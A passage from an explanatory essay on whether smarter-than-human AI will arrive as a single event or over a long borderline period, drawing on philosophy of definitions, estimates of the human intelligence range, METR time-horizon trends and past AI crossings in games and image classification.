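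Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. A better model that typically gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity also measures only the model, so someone would still have to decide how far ahead of people a given score puts it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step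 reasoning.

Altman and Brockman think the test for going beyond the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. This is more promising than the perplexity score because it gives a reason for putting the line in one place rather than another.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a rival proposal on the same day. According to Diario TI, he wants the law to set the rules, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The waiting period is given in days, but someone would still have to define how large an increase in capability counts as "much more capable".

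### Does a stipulated line change the subject?

If someone asks when machines will become smarter than people and is told when a machine is likely to score 100 on a list of tasks, they could fairly complain that their question wasn't answered. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar complaint about Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Strawson thought this changed the subject and left the original problem unsolved.

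Carnap answered that we should judge a replacement by how useful it is, as long as it stays reasonably close to the original. For example, people once called whales fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that left whales out, and it proved far more useful for describing animals. This changed the word's meaning, but few people would now say that zoologists had stopped talking about fish.

By that standard, some of the stipulated lines are much better than others. A definition of superintelligence that includes film recommendations no longer matches the original idea, and neither does one that depends on profits. The ten domains are much closer to what people mean by human-level intelligence. Similarly, lawmakers could have set the age of majority at 17 or 19 without seeming to misunderstand adulthood, but not at 5 or 40. The purpose of the law rules out most ages, and lawmakers choose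 one of the rest.

But a purpose justifies a line only for that purpose. In the United States, people can usually vote at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21, and nobody thinks one of these ages must be the true beginning of adulthood. Similarly, a safety rule might need a line that errs early, while a contract needs one that both parties can check. If each line is reasonable, smarter-than-human intelligence will have several arrival dates, and there will be no further question about which is the real one.

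The choice of purpose is also rarely neutral. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people disagree about AGI partly because they want different things from AI, and that a purely technical-looking definition can hide this. The definition in OpenAI's charter, for instance, focuses on paid work and so leaves out caring for a relative at home. A committee that fixed one line for everybody would therefore settle a political question as well as a verbal one.

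A defender of stipulation can accept all of this, since lawmakers set the age of adulthood at eighteen without believing that a person's brain suddenly changes on that birthday. Someone who agrees with the Singularity Institute that the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence is the moment that makes the future unlike the past has more trouble accepting it. They need a line that matters because of what lies on either side of it, and choosing to draw the line at the hundredth point on a test doesn't make that point more important than the ninety-ninth.

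People can easily forget that a line was stipulated. *agi (disambiguation)* compares the debate about AGI with popular discussion of climate change, which often treats 1.5 degrees of warming as the point after which disaster becomes unstoppable. Governments chose that figure as a target. The real tipping points differ from region to region, and scientists can't say exactly where they are. The damage from wildfires and lost species grows both before and after any of them. The essay predicts that some company will eventually declare that it has reached AGI, that people will argue online about whether it counts, and that the world will look much the same as the day before.

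## How long the borderline period lasts

Nobody falls asleep at an exact moment, but it usually takes only a few minutes. It is still an event, and people can truthfully say that they fell asleep at about eleven. Latin didn't turn into French at an exact moment either, but that change took several centuries, and whole generations spent their lives speaking something in between, so it is more like an era than an event.

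How much the greyscale objection matters in practice depends on how long the borderline period lasts. If the most capable systems are borderline cases for only a week, a historian won't be able to name the hour when smarter-than-human intelligence arrived but can probably name the month, and nearly everything else that happens will fall clearly before or after the crossing. If they are borderline cases for thirty years, wars, elections and entire careers will take place during that period. The sorites argument works equally well in both cases, so it gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

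### Width divided by speed

The length of the borderline period is the width of the borderline region divided by the speed at which AI crosses it. An estimate is useful even though the region has no sharp edges, just as it is useful for a driver going 50 miles an hour to know that 100 miles of fog will take about two hours to cross.

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Suppose that "smarter than human" clearly doesn't apply to systems with horizons below 8 hours, roughly a working day, and clearly applies to those with horizons above 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. These cutoffs are invented. The upper cutoff is 250 times the lower, or about 8 doublings, so the borderline period lasts about 32 months if horizons double every 4 months and about 56 months if they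 double every 7.

Other edges give other lengths:

| Borderline region | Doublings | Length at 4 months each | Length at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 160 hours (a week's work to a month's) | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 to 2,000 hours (a day's work to a year's) | 8 | 32 months | 56 months |
| 1 to 20,000 hours (an hour's work to ten years') | 14.3 | 57 months | 100 months |

Small disagreements about where the borderline cases start and end make little difference on this scale. Starting them at 4 hours instead of 8 adds only one doubling. But large disagreements about both the endpoints and the speed of doubling can turn a period of eight months into one of eight years.

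The speed of improvement may also change. If the first doubling takes 4 months, 8 doublings take about 23 months if each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and about 46 months if each takes 10 per cent more. If improvement became strongly self-sustaining, AI might cross even a wide borderline region in weeks.

### The size of the human range

Until people say which humans they mean, the borderline region is at least as wide as the gap between an average person and a genius.

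Yudkowsky thinks the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is small. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he draws a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end. He argues that the two humans have brains with the same parts and perhaps minor genetic differences, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was smarter. If he is right, and machines move along the line at a steady pace, they will pass from the village idiot to Einstein almost immediately. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said Einstein should be far off to the right.

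A commenter on the essay replied that the line has no units. Everyone can agree on the order of the points, but depending on the scale, Einstein might be 20 per cent smarter than the commenter, or three or ten times as smart. Another commenter distinguished a scale of how much design work a mind requires from a scale of what it can achieve. The distance from chimpanzee to human is obviously much greater than that between two humans on the first scale, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve, but this is less obvious on the second. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought.

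This reply makes his diagram much less useful for predicting how long the crossing will take. We can convert a distance on the line into months only if we know how fast machines move along it, and nobody can measure speed on a scale without units.

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the human range, measured by performance, is large compared with the space below it. It cites a 1957 study in which the best scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a university mathematics contest in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that these gaps may owe a lot to training or to skills other than general ability. Other measures give smaller gaps. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities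 that have a natural scale, such as running, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good.

AI Impacts also gives a good reason not to infer much from the similarity of human brains. The fastest and slowest runners have bodies of nearly the same design, but their speeds are very different. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but we can't learn from this how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may be built very much like anyone else's, but it doesn't follow that engineers could easily get from an AI at that person's level to one at the level of a living human.

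A rough calculation by tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a post on LessWrong, tries to supply the missing units. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) It goes as follows:

1. The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of up to 17 per cent.
2. Differences in brain volume, which roughly track neuron numbers, explain about 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence test scores.
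3. If neuron numbers had to explain all of the variance, their standard deviation would have to be about 4.5 times as large, or 76 per cent.
4. The cleverest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, which gives that person the equivalent of about 6 times the average number of neurons.
5. A language model with 6 times as many parameters needs about 36 times as much computing power to train well, which is about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

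Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would go from the level of the average person to that of the greatest genius in about a year and a half.

Tickybob calls this a toy model that is easy to criticize. It assumes that human intelligence follows a bell curve, and commenters pointed out that the curve is partly a convention, because IQ test publishers rescale raw scores to produce it. One was open to the idea that intelligence has no natural scale. The fifth step also assumes that brains improve with size the same way language models do, which tickybob thinks is probably wrong. So the result mainly shows that a short crossing is possible on fairly ordinary assumptions about how fast AI is improving.

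*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the opposite view, that at many mental tasks the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. If so, AI could be useful enough to change the economy long before it was capable enough to threaten human survival.

### Predictions of a gradual arrival

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, commented on Vinge's essay in 1998. He had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a machine that thought like a person, only faster, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that human scientists already had human-level intelligence and hadn't worked out how to make people much smarter. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades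 or even centuries.

More also argued that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money and people's cooperation to change anything, so its effects on the world would be gradual. This is plausible, but it has no bearing on how long the borderline period lasts. A laboratory could go from a system clearly below human level to one clearly above it in a week, and the economy could then take fifty years to adjust, which would make the change an event with slow consequences, like the invention of printing.

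A remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted on Willison's blog (2023), also suggests a slow approach. Knuth was fascinated that so many novelists had described life after a singularity, while as far as he knew none had realized that there would almost surely first be a world in which machines are, say, "0.01% intelligent" and millions of people can use them at almost no cost.

Knuth was right about this, but machines could take a long time to reach the borderline period and still pass through it quickly. Suppose that "0.01% intelligent" means one ten-thousandth of human ability on some scale, and that ability doubles every year. Machines that start there need about 13 years to reach the human level. If the borderline cases are those between 80 and 125 per cent of that level, machines pass through all of them in less than eight months.

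In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He expected people to get used to each advance, so that soon after a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, they start to wonder when it will write a novel. He described progress as "one smooth curve".

Gradual change can still be fast. Altman expected agents that do real mental work in 2025, systems that have original insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, and he thought the 2030s were likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. He thought people could adapt to this pace as they went, but it is very fast compared with the Industrial Revolution. He also wrote that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. If the borderline period had begun by 2025 and continued into the 2030s, it would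 last at least five years.

### How long earlier crossings took

AI has already passed people at some narrower tasks, and AI Impacts has tried to find out how long it took in each case to go from beginner level to beating the best humans. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, where a beginner has about 800 and the highest human rating on record is 2882. A program reached about 800 in 1957. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date, 49 years later, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902.

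| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best player, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above every human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
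| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |

The early dates are uncertain. The chess figure for 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its own data somewhat unreliable, partly because Wikipedia's accounts contradict each other. It counts the draughts program Chinook as roughly equal to the world champion based on six drawn games, after which the champion withdrew because of illness. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) had to make informed guesses about the first programs, which didn't play in tournaments. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, had a related problem because researchers had compared some programs only with experts. But even if the dates were off by five or ten years,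 AI would still have taken decades to cross the human range in most of the games.

Programs crossed the human range quickly at classifying photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a contest in which programs had five guesses at what each picture showed. The winning program of 2012 was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, which was better than an untrained person. By 2015 another program's error rate was 4.5 per cent, slightly better than the best trained person's. But the untrained level comes from five people who tried the task, and the trained level from the better of two annotators. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories. If millions of people had competed at it since childhood, as they do at chess, the best of them would probably have been harder to beat, and the crossing would have taken longer.

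The later crossings also seem to be shorter. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) counts 21 years from the game's release in 1998, which came four decades after the first chess programs. The shorter times may mean that AI is speeding up, but they may also reflect when AI Impacts made the list. A crossing that started in 2012 and took thirty years couldn't have appeared on a 2020 list of completed crossings.

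According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems for detecting this eye disease were almost as good as experts from the start but took around ten years to close the remaining gap.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, takes the games as evidence that general AI will also need some time to get from the least skilled human work to AI research. But she gives reasons it might be quicker. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, while by her very rough estimate a human brain would gain about 300 from doubling in size. Going from beginner to world champion takes about 42 doublings at 50 points each, but about 7 at 300. If general AI improves with hardware as brains seem to, it could cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did.

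### How fast AI is improving now

AI research in 2026 has far more money and computing power behind it than chess programming ever did, so current measurements are a better guide to its speed. METR (2026) revised its time horizons in January 2026 and found that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on its older set of tasks. In the illustration with 8 doublings, the faster rate shortens the borderline period from about 43 months to about 34.

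The horizons of particular models are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for doubts about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is 2.3 times too high, AI both enters and leaves the borderline region a little over one doubling later than it seems to, so the length of the period stays the same. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one error that would affect the doubling time. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

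Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

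The required reliability also matters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. On the invented edges, it had entered the borderline region at 50 per cent, but at 80 per cent it was almost three doublings short, which is 11 months at 4 months per doubling. The 12-hour figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours.

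The upper edge is even more doubtful. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Seven of the eight doublings in the illustration lie above 16 hours, so the calculation depends heavily on the trend continuing in a range that nobody could measure reliably.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend already doesn't describe ordinary work. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of the tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart. If horizons in real work doubled only once a year, the eight doublings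 would take eight years. But four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and Naam has little or no data from Anthropic, where progress may have been fastest.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes what METR found in 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a period of 32 months would shrink to 16, with a range of 11 to 25. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could explain the results from public models, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the models Anthropic had kept to itself are included. The borderline period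 could therefore start later and look shorter to outsiders than to the people building the systems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, gives another measure of speed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year since April 2024, and an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 puts it at 14 a year since September 2024. To estimate how long the borderline period lasts, we also need the width of the borderline region in points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and its GPT-6 Astra 167, a gap of about 41 points. If the region were that wide, crossing it would take about three years at 14 points a year, and half that at twice the speed.

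Progress on single tests has been much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, 14 months later. But the problems weren't quite the same, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43.

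ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent less than six months later, in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Changing the harness therefore added 37 points, more than half as much as the gain between March and September.

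A rapid rise in test scores doesn't show that AI crossed the human range as quickly, because the speed of the rise also depends on how much the test's problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a system's ability rises by one point a month and it solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. If a test's problems range in difficulty from 50 to 55, the system goes from solving none of them to solving all of them in five months. If they range from 20 to 80, this takes five years at the same rate of improvement.

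### Why fast crossings can add up to a slow one

Suppose that only ten abilities matter and that they matter equally. Each year, AI goes from clearly below people to clearly above them at one ability, and the change takes a month. Some reasonable people will call a system smarter than human once it is ahead at four abilities, and others will wait until it is ahead at nine. AI is then a borderline case for five years, from the fourth change to the ninth, although each change took only a month.

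Programs caught up with the best people at draughts in 1994 and overtook people at chess in 2006, at classifying photographs in 2015 and at Go in 2017. They took three years to pass through the human range at classifying photographs, but 23 years separate the first of these dates from the last. This is why Grace doubts that combining many skills, which pass through the human range at different times, would make general performance change much faster.

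Recent results suggest that the dates will stay spread out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially on a set of tasks that now included much longer ones. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by having a program check its answers, but this is much harder for something like choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

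On the other hand, the game programs were separate inventions, so there was no reason for them to overtake people at the same time. A language model is one system with many abilities, and a better way of training it can improve most of them at once, so they should pass human level closer together. AI that speeds up research might also help developers find ways to train the abilities that lag behind. It also matters which abilities those are, because many people will still hesitate to call a system smarter than human if its only remaining weakness is choosing research directions, but few would if it were sorting photographs.

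Even if progress speeds up, smarter-than-human AI might not arrive in a single event. Genewein and colleagues think that AI may keep accelerating after it reaches human level, which could make the usual picture of one great step inaccurate. They suggest that society might instead go through a series of transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.
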